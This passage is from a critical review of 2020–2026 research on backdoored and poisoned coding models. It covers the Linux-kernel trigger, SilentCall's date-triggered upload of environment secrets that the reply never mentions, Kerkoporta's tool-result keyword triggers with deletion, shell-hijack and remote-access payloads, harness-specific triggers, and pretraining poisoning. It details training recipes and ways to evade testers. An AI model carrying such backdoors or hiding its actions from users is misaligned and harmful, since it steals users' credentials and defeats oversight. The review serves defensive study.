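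Poisoning also reduced ordinary coding ability more than the authors' summary suggests. They report a loss of less than 5 percent on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems. But the input-validation model's scores fell from 85.4 to 80.0 percent on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 percent on MBPP. The model poisoned for database flaws lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. Someone comparing it with the original would see the decline, but a user who had never tried the original might not notice.

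These experiments dealt with one missing function at a time. An agent would read many files in the same style, which might make the trigger more reliable, but it would also run tests and revise its code, which might remove some of the flaws. The experiments did not measure either effect.

### The Linux kernel as the trigger

Project identity singles out a victim more precisely than the style of a formatter, which has thousands of users. Schuster and colleagues used project identity to attack autocompleters in 2020, and the security company AISLE tried it on current open-weight models in 2026. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the company's experiment. The models fixed security bugs correctly everywhere but added one extra line when the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones.

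The extra line only printed a message to the system's log, so it was a harmless stand-in for a real payload. Mada trained five models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They ranged from 8 to 117 billion parameters, and training each took one GPU and at most a few hours, at a cost of about $30. Most runs used 2,500 examples:

| Training examples | Number | Extra line? |
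|---|---|---|
| Fixes to Linux kernel files | 802 | Yes |
| The same bugs in other C projects, including other operating-system kernels | 787 | No |
| Fixes in Python, JavaScript and Go | 775 | No |
| Fixes from AISLE's own production work | 136 | No |

The second group did most to make the trigger precise, because it required the models to find something that set Linux apart. Without it, a model could have learned to add the line to any C code or any operating-system kernel.

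Mada tested every model on the same 941 prompts. The results were identical for all five.

| Test prompts | Number | Fixes with the extra line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100 |
| Linux files kept out of training | 463 | 100 |
| Other C projects and kernels | 162 | 0 |
| Other languages and production fixes | 166 | 0 |

Every fix was also correct. These are the cleanest results in this section, but the test was easier than it appears from the numbers.

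The 463 prompts in the second row came from four kernel files. Mada writes that the result held across nine parts of the kernel, but four files can't cover nine parts, so the wider claim must rest on files whose paths the models had seen in training. The untriggered prompts also overlapped with the training data. FreeBSD, OpenBSD, OpenSSL and nginx appeared in both, so the models had already been trained to respond normally to those projects. Zero in 328 untriggered prompts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent, and possibly more if many of the prompts were similar.

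It is also unclear what the models were recognising. Mada credits file paths and coding style, but a model could perhaps have passed the whole test from the path alone. The two published examples are toy functions of a few lines that look invented rather than taken from the kernel, placed under the paths of real kernel files. The contrasting training examples put the same bugs and fixes in other projects, which would have made the path an especially useful clue. Mada acknowledges that triggers based on a concept can end up tied to the wrong cue, but reports no test with real kernel code under a neutral path, or with unrelated code under a kernel path.

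An attacker may only need the model to recognise the file path. An agent normally has to name a file to open or edit it, so the path will be in its context whenever it works on the kernel. But a backdoor tied to paths might miss a manufacturer's version of the kernel with a different layout, and might fire in an unrelated project with the same directory names.

Each prompt supplied the bug report and the vulnerable code, and the model answered with a single edit. It did not have to work as an agent, searching the repository, running tests or dealing with a long history of observations. The experiment shows that a model can learn to change one edit according to the project it is given, but it did not test whether the backdoor would stay precise over a 40-step session.

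Mada argues that a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would approve the patches. Kernel maintainers read patches more closely and would probably question a stray log message, which in one example is the first statement in the function. A subtle memory error would be harder to spot, but also harder to train a model to insert, and this experiment did not include one. AISLE sells a security product that can run on a customer's own machines with open-weight models, and the post ends by inviting readers to try it, so the company has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. The basic result is still plausible and easy for others to check.

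Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed these models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains only Python projects, so a model could complete every task without encountering the kernel.

### Models that fire on triggers they never saw

Experiments from July 2026 make the near misses in AISLE's training data look more important. The researchers trained 61 versions of a small code-completion model with 350 million parameters. They compared triggers that were comments resembling routine code-review notes with triggers that were structural changes to the code. The structural changes, such as renaming a variable, adding code that never runs, or writing a number as a sum, did not affect the program's behaviour.

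With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, the comments triggered a payload about 91 percent of the time, and the models also produced one on 2 percent of clean code. At the same poison rate, a model trained on five structural triggers produced a payload 31 percent of the time when triggered and on 17.5 percent of clean code, which would make it far easier to catch.

The researchers measured specificity by dividing how often a trigger produced its own payload by how often it produced one belonging to a different trigger:

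$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average rate of the trigger's own payload}}{\text{average rate of the other triggers' payloads}}$$

The ratio was about 268 for comments and 1.25 for structural changes. The second figure exaggerates the confusion because the five structural triggers shared three payloads, so a correct payload could also be counted as a wrong one.

In a simpler test that avoids that problem, the researchers trained five models on one structural trigger each, then tested each model on the other four. In four of the five models, the backdoor activated on these unfamiliar triggers 35 to 55 percent of the time, not much less than the 45 to 63 percent for their own. These models appear to have learned to react to slightly unusual-looking code rather than to a particular change.

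The fifth model, whose trigger was a renamed function, fired on unfamiliar triggers at most 7 percent of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that it had learned a more distinctive cue. But in the same test it fired on its own trigger only 5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent in another test, so its low rate on unfamiliar triggers is weak evidence of precision. The test also did not measure how often each of these models fired on unaltered code. If those rates were close to the combined model's 17.5 percent, much of the apparent response to new triggers was ordinary false firing.

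Comment triggers were also somewhat inexact. In models trained with one short comment as the trigger, the backdoor also activated on 14.5 to 22 percent of prompts that expressed the same idea in a full English sentence the models had never seen. A tester who guessed roughly what the trigger was about would have had a fair chance of setting it off.

The structural triggers were probably so vague because every altered function in a single-trigger model's training data had a payload attached, so the model saw no harmless alterations. Chain-of-Trigger's broken sequences, the paired scripts in *Poison with Style* and AISLE's other C projects were all near misses, examples that resembled the trigger but had no payload. Size may matter too, since even the smallest of AISLE's models had more than 20 times as many parameters as the single-trigger models. No experiment has yet trained a large model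 on a structural trigger with and without near misses, which would separate the two explanations.

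## Hidden tool calls in open-weight coding models, autumn 2026

The models trained to react to coding style or project identity added harmful code to a file, which someone then had to run. In September and November 2026, two groups trained open-weight models whose payload was a tool call, which the harness executes as soon as the model emits it. Both groups assumed that an attacker publishes a finished model and a victim downloads it. One backdoor reacts to the date, and the other to text the agent finds in a repository.

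### Calls the harness can run directly

The agents of 2024 wrote their actions as text, and each harness extracted the commands in its own way. A current harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. Syros and colleagues write the list as $\mathcal{T} = \{t_1, \dots, t_m\}$, where tool $t_j$ has schema $\Omega_j$. At step $k$, the model either writes a message to the user or emits a call:

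$$a_k = t_j(\text{args}), \qquad \text{args} \models \Omega_j$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the arguments satisfy the schema, which constrains only the form of the call. A shell tool's schema requires little more than a command string, so a command that uploads the user's passwords passes the check, as does one that runs the tests.

Shared formats, such as the Model Context Protocol for describing tools, let users swap models in the same harness, but they also make malicious calls more portable.

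Structured calls also separate what an agent does from what it tells the user. In one turn, an agent can send several calls to the harness and then a closing message to the user. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each call at first, then, once they have seen enough correct results, to turn on automatic approval and read only the agent's summary.

### A date and one extra call

For *SilentCall*, released in September, Pallakonda and colleagues had language models write 9,455 usable conversations in which an assistant uses shell commands to do routine software work that a user requests. The conversations cover topics such as containers, databases and cloud services, and include realistic tool output.

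They then made two copies of each conversation. The clean copy has a year before 2026 in its system message. The poisoned copy has the year 2026, and the assistant's first tool-using turn contains a second call. This call uploads the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) to the attacker's storage. A made-up confirmation of the upload follows. Everything else is identical, including the assistant's reply to the user. They used about a third of the conversations for training, with equal numbers of clean and poisoned copies, and kept the rest for testing.

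The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They made three poisoned versions of each, one using only supervised fine-tuning and two adding different forms of reinforcement learning afterwards. All six versions emitted the upload on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests and at most 0.6 percent of ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning changed the success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In 95 to 97 percent of successful attacks, the upload accompanied the call the user wanted. In the rest, it appeared alone, which a user would be more likely to notice.

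A victim would have had good reason to pick one of these models. The poisoned models made the correct tool call on 88 to 90 percent of ordinary requests, compared with 57.3 and 60.4 percent for the original models. Fine-tuning on the clean copies alone improved accuracy nearly as much, so the poison made little difference. The poisoned 8B models stayed within about 0.6 points of the original on an average of 18 general benchmarks. The poisoned 4B models lost about 6 points, but the 4B model fine-tuned without poison lost 7.

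The attack figures count calls the models emitted. The storage address did not exist, and the researchers ran nothing against a real system. The test and training conversations came from the same generator and used the same payload. The models were trained on 3,181 poisoned examples, far more than the minimum found necessary in the group's separate study of 161 training runs. The results therefore show that a model can learn this rule almost perfectly in one kind of short conversation, but they are much weaker evidence about long sessions in a real harness.

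### Why the reply leaves out the upload

With greedy decoding, where a model always picks the most probable next token, none of the six poisoned models mentioned the upload in any triggered reply. With more random sampling, the share of replies that mentioned it stayed below 0.4 percent at every setting. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the original model's context, that model mentioned the upload in over 90 percent of its replies.

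Nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded silence. It came from the way the researchers made the poisoned copies. Let $h$ be the conversation up to the reply, $c$ the malicious call, $r$ its result and $y$ the reply. Apart from the year, the two copies train the model to do this:

$$\text{clean: increase } \pi_\theta(y \mid h) \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: increase } \pi_\theta(y \mid h, c, r)$$

The reply $y$ is the same in both conversations and was written for the one without an upload, so the model learns that the extra call and its result should not change what it writes. An attacker who only inserts a call therefore gets a model that doesn't mention the upload, and would have to rewrite the replies to get one that did.

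The same researchers had argued earlier, in *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), that fine-tuning alone often fails to hide malicious intent. They added reinforcement learning with a reward that dropped to zero if the model's reply or reasoning contained an incriminating word. Their results gave little support for this step. With greedy decoding, the model trained by fine-tuning alone never mentioned the upload. Across 21 levels of randomness, the reported averages imply that about four replies mentioned it without reinforcement learning and about three with it. *SilentCall* drops the claim and attributes the silence to the copied replies.

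That explanation is convincing, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers inserted the upload into the original model's context but did not report doing the same for the model fine-tuned on clean copies. Training on those copies also teaches a style of reply, perhaps one that sticks closely to the user's request. That style may explain some of the silence, in which case even a model fine-tuned only on clean copies would report its actions less fully than the original.

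The measure of silence is also narrow, because the researchers searched the replies for a distinctive part of the payload and checked the matches by hand. They could have missed a reply that described the upload loosely, for example as a backup. They report no equivalent figure for the models' reasoning. Anyone who looks at the actions can still see the call, because the harness has to receive it to run it. One of the group's detectors relies on this and checks each call before it runs.

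### A trigger that needs no repository

The *SilentCall* trigger is in the system message that precedes the user's request, so searching the repository for suspicious text would not find it. Even if the date library developer's repository contained no hostile comment, issue or package, the agent would still upload her keys when she asked it to fix the leap-year test.

This trigger suits an attacker who wants as many victims as possible. Every user whose harness states the date reaches the trigger at about the same time, and the attacker doesn't have to know who they are. The trigger is a poor choice for targeting one company, and because it would expose many users to the payload at once, somebody would probably notice the uploads fairly soon. The backdoor would not activate in a harness that left the date out of the context.

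Pallakonda and colleagues describe the backdoor as active once the date reaches the chosen year, but all their triggered examples, in both training and testing, use 2026 itself. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model learned "2026 or later" or only "2026". The researchers also suggest that a region, an account or a topic could replace the date, which is plausible but untested.

### Building a backdoor that reacts to tool results

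In *Kerkoporta*, released in November, Syros and colleagues put the trigger in the result of a tool call, where an outsider could plant it. The trigger is a fixed, artificial keyword that can appear in a file's name or contents.

The researchers tested three payloads. The first deletes the agent's working files, which ends the task because nothing is left to work on. The second makes a lasting change to the user's shell, so that every later command also goes to the attacker. The third lets the attacker connect to the machine. The agent can still finish its job with the second and third payloads.

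They began with about 2,400 traces in which a large Qwen model solved coding tasks correctly in Claude Code. To poison a trace with a payload that lets the task continue, they did the following:

1. They chose one tool result in the trace and inserted the keyword.
2. They edited the agent's next turn so that its reasoning acknowledged the keyword and the malicious call appeared beside the ordinary one.
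3. They edited the following turn so that the reasoning noted that the payload had run and returned to the task.
4. They left the rest of the trace as it was.

For the deletion payload, they cut the trace after the malicious call and added a short closing turn. They feared that without it, the model would learn to make the call but not to stop, and might repeat it indefinitely.

Each poisoned trace had a clean counterfactual, a copy of the original trace without the keyword or the payload. In both versions, training scored the model only on what it wrote after the chosen tool result. The two examples share the same history and nearly the same tool result, so only the keyword accounts for their different continuations. Without such pairs, a model could learn to react to any long directory listing, for example. The clean C projects in the Linux-kernel experiment served a similar purpose, but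 they matched the poisoned examples much less closely.

After the fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks to repair the damage fine-tuning had done to its ordinary work. An automatic check of each solution determined the reward.

The poison rate is the number of poisoned traces relative to the number of clean traces, so a rate of 25 percent means about 600 poisoned traces and a rate of 50 percent means about 1,200. The poisoned share of the whole training set is smaller because the set also includes counterfactuals.

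### Five unfamiliar repositories

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested them on tasks from five open-source repositories that had not appeared in the poisoned traces. They ran each task 20 times with the keyword in the repository and 20 times without it.

At poison rates of 10 percent or less, neither model carried out the payload in these repositories, although some attacks succeeded on held-out tasks from the training collection. The researchers tested these low rates only with the payload that leaks later commands. The table gives average success at the two higher poison rates.

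| Payload | 4B, 25% poison | 4B, 50% poison | 9B, 25% poison | 9B, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working files | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Leak later commands | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Give the attacker access | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

On the held-out familiar tasks, the backdoor succeeded between 85.9 and 100 percent of the time at both poison rates. At the 25 percent rate, it still failed about half the time in new repositories, so an attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would have wrongly concluded that it was reliable. The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to backdoor.

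The averages combine very different results, as the figures for the command-leaking payload show:

| Repository and task | Where the keyword was | 4B, 25% poison | 4B, 50% poison | 9B, 25% poison | 9B, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad: list and explain the files | File name | 40.0 | 78.9 | 30.0 | 36.8 |
| isarray: read and summarise the project | File contents | 15.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
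| Typer: find marked comments and implement them | File contents | 95.0 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |
| dotenv: list and describe the tests | File name | 13.3 | 100 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| cli-spinners: report the version and purpose | File contents | 0 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |

At a 25 percent poisoning rate, the 4B model never carried out any of the three payloads in cli-spinners, but it carried them out 90 to 95 percent of the time in Typer. The Typer task tells the agent to act on comments it finds, which may make it more likely to act on the keyword too. The overall ranges are rough because there were only five repositories, and replacing one could change an average by many percentage points.

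The success rates count only the runs in which the agent saw the keyword, which was 11 of 20 in one set of dotenv runs. This is a sensible way to measure the backdoor itself, but a real attack would also fail in sessions where the agent never opened the file containing the keyword.

The tasks also made it fairly easy for a trigger to work. Only the Typer task required any coding, while the others required the agent to read a few files and describe them. Syros and colleagues emphasise long coding sessions, and their training traces came from real coding work. But the tests in new repositories don't show what happens when the keyword appears late in a difficult repair, for example in the thirtieth observation.

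Eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate had no false triggers. The exception was the 9B model with the access payload at 50 percent poison, which fired in a quarter of its clean runs in left-pad but in none of its clean runs in other repositories. Each combination had only about 100 clean runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent even where no false triggers were seen. At that rate, a team running thousands of sessions would have a good chance of seeing one.

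### The same model in another harness

The poisoned traces came from Claude Code, but a publisher doesn't control which harness people use. Syros and colleagues therefore ran the models poisoned at 50 percent, without further training, in OpenAI's Codex and the open-source harness Pi.

| Model | Claude Code (%) | Pi (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 |
| 9B | 91.0 | 77.0 | 63.0 |

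Pi and Claude Code offer similar shell tools. The Codex tool has a different name and needs the command in two parts, so the model has to write the payload in a form it did not learn from the poisoned traces. Getting the backdoor to fire in another harness was difficult, but when it did fire, the model reproduced the payload almost exactly.

The results again varied by repository. In cli-spinners, the 4B model succeeded every time in Claude Code and never in Pi or Codex. In Typer, the 9B model succeeded every time in all three harnesses. Structured calls make a backdoor portable, as Syros and colleagues argue, but a publisher who tested it in one harness could not assume it would succeed as often in another.

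The Claude Code column doesn't match the earlier results. The earlier averages for the command-leaking payload at the same poison rate were 94.8 percent for the 4B model and 84.1 percent for the 9B model, compared with 97.0 and 91.0 percent here. The researchers don't explain the difference. They say only that the harness comparison used a payload that lets the task continue, but the figures for the access payload don't match either.

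The two averages differ by 7 points, most likely because the Claude Code tests were run again. Most of that gap comes from one repository, left-pad. In the first set of runs, the 9B model leaked commands there in 7 of the 19 runs in which it saw the keyword (36.8 percent). In the harness comparison, its success rate there was 65 percent, or 13 of 20 if every run counted. With so few runs, chance could easily produce this difference. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the study may also be due to chance.

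### Binding the backdoor to one harness

An attacker may instead want the backdoor to work in only one harness, to reach a particular group of users or to avoid testers who use a different one. The model can tell harnesses apart by the tools they offer. Syros and colleagues chose a tool $t$ that they considered exclusive to Claude Code and made it part of the condition:

$$\text{payload at step } k+1 \iff \text{keyword} \in o_k \ \text{ and } \ t \in \mathcal{T}$$

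where $o_k$ is the latest observation. The agent never has to use the tool, which only has to be on the list that the harness sends.

A model could easily learn to respond to the keyword or the tool alone, so the researchers added training examples of normal behaviour with only the keyword or only the tool. They also shuffled the order of the tools and rewrote half of the keyword-only examples in Pi's format to keep the model from relying on an incidental feature of Claude Code's tool list.

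With both conditions met, the payload succeeded 62.8 percent of the time for the 4B model and 95.0 percent for the 9B model. Removing the tool while keeping the keyword reduced both rates to zero, as did running the models in Pi. Without the keyword, the 9B model was slightly less precise, with false-trigger rates of 5 percent in Claude Code with the tool, 1 percent in Claude Code without it, and 2 percent in Pi.

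Tests in a simplified set-up can miss this kind of backdoor. The researchers reduced Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset to keep their experiments manageable. A defender who did the same might remove the tool that the backdoor depends on, and then fail to detect the backdoor even after guessing the keyword.

### The reasoning has to mention the trigger

The poisoned traces contained reasoning sentences that acknowledged the keyword and the payload. Syros and colleagues tested whether the models needed these sentences by leaving them out and changing nothing else, using the command-leaking payload at 50 percent poison.

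| Poisoned traces | 4B, familiar tasks (%) | 4B, new repositories (%) | 9B, familiar tasks (%) | 9B, new repositories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the acknowledgement | 85.9 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 84.1 |
| Without it | 1.6 | 1.0 | 60.9 | 0.0 |

Without the acknowledgement, the attack almost never worked in new repositories, although the 9B model still carried out the payload on most familiar tasks.

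A possible explanation is that the acknowledgement splits one hard step into two easier ones. A reasoning model normally writes a lot about the user's task before it acts. If the poisoned trace has ordinary reasoning followed by an unrelated malicious call, the model must learn to link the call to a keyword that appeared before all that reasoning. If the model first writes that it has seen the keyword, that statement is in its context and the call follows naturally from it. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

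The acknowledgement helps defenders because a person or program that reads the agent's reasoning would find the attack stated there, even though the closing message may mention only the user's task. An attacker could try to remove this clue. In a 2026 study by Severi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Kerkoporta*, staged training made a poisoned model produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked innocent. Syros and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that the same approach might work for coding agents and that larger models may need less help, but they tested neither idea.

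### What this means for the findings of 2024

Syros and colleagues also adapted *BadAgent*'s method to their own models and tests. In the new repositories, it succeeded 1.0 percent of the time with the 4B model and never with the 9B model. They conclude that fine-tuning on a trigger and an action, without the acknowledgement, does not produce a reliable backdoor in modern reasoning models.

This result adds less than it seems to, because it may well be the experiment from the previous table reported again. Their adaptation left out the acknowledgement and kept the other conditions fixed, which is also how they describe the earlier experiment, and the two percentages are the same. It is also not quite a test of the original method, because the command-line example that Wang and colleagues published contained an acknowledgement in the agent's line of thought, which the adaptation removed.

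The new results suggest that the written admissions, which looked like careless giveaways, may have helped the 2024 attacks work. Neither group in 2024 tested this by removing them. The older models did not produce long reasoning of their own, so the admissions may have mattered less for them. The new results do not show that the 2024 attacks were weaker than reported.

*BadAgent*'s success rates of 85 percent and above came from held-out parts of the collection that supplied its training data. That kind of test can be misleading, since the 9B model without the acknowledgement scored 60.9 percent on familiar tasks and zero in new repositories.

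*SilentCall* has the same weakness. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained reasoning models, and they describe their poisoned conversations as unchanged except for the year and the added call and result, with no acknowledgement. Their models still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. This may not contradict *Kerkoporta*, because all the *SilentCall* tests used conversations from the training generator and so correspond to *Kerkoporta*'s familiar tasks. *SilentCall* also used more than twice as many poisoned examples, and it always put the date in the system message, where it is easier to find than a keyword in a tool result. Running the *SilentCall* models in a real harness on real repositories would show whether a backdoor that is silent in its reply and needs no acknowledgement can still work in unfamiliar settings. Neither group has published such a test.

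### Can a poisoned model beat a clean one?

Syros and colleagues write that their backdoored models can outperform the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, which would give victims a reason to adopt them. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows average scores, including runs that hit the time limit.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Attack success (%) |
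|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | n/a |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | n/a |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 48.6 | 82.2 |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

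The claim holds for the 4B model on TerminalBench-Lite, where it finished 4.6 points above the original, but on SWE-bench Verified it stayed 2 points below. The 9B model scored below its original on both benchmarks at every stage, and its final score on SWE-bench Verified was no better than before the reinforcement learning.

The 9B model looks better if we drop the runs that hit the time limit. Its TerminalBench-Lite score is then 57.8 percent after 22 steps, compared with 51.3 percent for the original. Syros and colleagues report these figures to separate slowness from inability, and the figures do suggest that the poisoned model can solve many tasks when it finishes. But slowness is part of the damage, because users will count an agent that never finishes as a failure. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the number of 9B runs that hit the limit on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46 to 92, which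 the researchers attribute to the model imitating its teacher's longer reasoning. Dropping the runs that hit the limit also removes different tasks for different models, and probably the harder ones.

There is also no evidence that the poisoning caused the 4B model's gain. The original model received no reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the training. Reinforcement learning can raise the score without poison. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied it to an unpoisoned Qwen3.5-9B, the larger of the two models that Syros and colleagues attacked, and its score on the same benchmark rose from 49.4 to 65.6 percent. They trained for far longer and used a different harness, so the size of that gain can't be applied to the 4B model. A fair test would give the clean 4B model the same 12 steps of reinforcement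 learning.

Part of the gain may come from practice with the harness. Syros and colleagues used the same harness, Terminus 2, for both the reinforcement learning and the benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found it brittle with small models because it makes them send raw keystrokes to the terminal. A 4B model that learned to handle the keystrokes better would score higher without becoming better at coding.

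If the published 4B model scores higher than the original on a benchmark people trust, they have a reason to install it, wherever the improvement came from. An attacker could also train a clean model to score higher first and then fine-tune it to add the backdoor, though adding the backdoor would probably undo some of the gain.

The evidence that the backdoor survives the repair is stronger. Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by at most 2 points in either model. As with Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent, the reward depended only on solving ordinary tasks, so nothing discouraged the payload. Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence, which is fair for the short training they tried, at most 22 steps. Ivison and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps, and nobody has yet tested whether this backdoor would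 survive that many.

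## Poisoned pretraining data and the amount of poison needed

Unlike a model's publisher, someone who posts poisoned web pages can't control the training that later turns a base model into an agent. Researchers tested whether a backdoor can survive such training, in 2024 on chatbots and in October 2026 on a model that writes shell commands.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger phrase to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with a harmful request. A fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers about certain products and facts.

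They then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. All the attacks except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of a model's pretraining data. Earlier research estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of one open training set, so those edits would amount to nearly 0.3 percent of it. But 0.1 percent of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, and if an attack's success depends on the poisoned share, the attacker needs more poisoned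 text as models and their training sets grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data mattered very little. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

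Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. If $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole dataset, this curve fitted their results:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

On this curve, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit too. Even so, making the dataset 100 times larger clearly gave little protection.

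The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the training procedure stays the same. Another experiment trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger. Reducing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80 percent success from 20 to 90.

The 250-document result also comes from base models with no chat training. Simulated safety training mostly removed the German backdoor, after 50 to 100 examples in GPT-3.5's case. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, so a developer would have had to know the payload to write them. The researchers left open whether a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action would need more poison.

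### Documents that state a rule

Hu and colleagues studied that question with a payload that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration is ordinary prose that states the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. One declaration is a commit message that describes a routine fix and mentions that a certain path now triggers an installation step.

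Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents. For the declarations, the researchers generated 500,000 documents by combining 20 technical domains, 500 topics per domain and 50 styles, such as changelogs and forum answers. At 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, these documents average about 200 tokens each.

They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on this corpus, then trained them on clean data in three stages:

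1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them shell commands and other technical help and half general, plus about 15,000 safety examples.
2. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks that a program could check.

The table shows how often models trained on declarations produced the payload after all three stages, averaged over three training runs. It gives the rate for a single attempt at each prompt and the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts.

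| Model | Ordinary path in the request: 1 attempt (%) | Ordinary path: 32 attempts (%) | Injected rare string: 1 attempt (%) | Injected rare string: 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7B | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4B | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Clean training did little to remove the backdoor, and the first stage, fine-tuning, made it trigger more often. The 4B models responded to the path within 32 attempts on 30.2 percent of prompts before fine-tuning and 92.0 percent after it. The next two stages barely changed this rate. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the base model had learned the rule but not the chat format in which it was later tested.

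If the weaker backdoor had the same 1.8 percent chance of success per attempt on every prompt with the rare string, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44 percent of prompts. The actual figure is 10.5 percent, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. An attacker would gain more by reaching many different requests than by repeating one.

Demonstrations worked far less well, reaching 3.2 percent in the 4B models with the path and zero with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

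Average attack success rose with model size, and the researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Three model sizes are weak evidence for this, especially since attack success with the path ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent across repeated runs of the 1.7B models.

### The trigger was in the user's message

In these experiments, the model received one message and wrote one reply, with no repository involved. In the rare-string tests, the message contained a harmless shell task followed by a short excerpt from a ticket, chat, log or configuration file that included the string. The researchers meant this to simulate prompt injection, but the model had not opened a file or run a command to get the text. The equivalent for the developer of the date library would be pasting a test log into her request instead of letting the agent run the tests.

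The result closest to a repository-borne trigger is therefore the weak one, 10.5 percent over 32 attempts. Moving the string to a random place in the request made little difference (12.5 percent). Hu and colleagues did not test a string in a tool result. It might work about as well, because the model still receives everything as one long text, or less well if it appears in the middle of a long file, several steps into a task.

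The 92 percent figure is for a path that the user typed. A coding agent often reads paths that nobody typed, in file listings and in the harness's description of the working directory, so a path trigger would suit an attack on coding agents very well. But we can't infer from the 92 percent figure how often the same path would work in a listing of 300 files.

The two tests also used different tasks. The path appeared in setup requests, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, which is close to what the payload provides. For the rare-string tests, the researchers rejected tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. The malicious command therefore fitted the user's request only in the path test, which may explain much of the gap between 92 and 10 percent.

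The poison caused the attacks, since models trained without it never produced the payload. It is less clear exactly what triggered the payload in the poisoned models. The researchers report no test in which the same setup requests contained another company's path, so we can't rule out that the models would produce the payload for almost any setup request that names a path.

### Fewer poisoned documents

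Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. The next table shows the results for declarations and the rare string after all the clean training. A success again means that at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. Each row is a single training run.

| Model | Pretraining tokens (billions) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 100 | 500,000 | 0.1 | 20.0 |
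| 4B | 100 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 4B | 100 | 2,500 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | 40 | 50,000 | 0.025 | 20.8 |
| 1.7B | 40 | 250 | 0.0001 | 0.0 |
| 0.6B | 15 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
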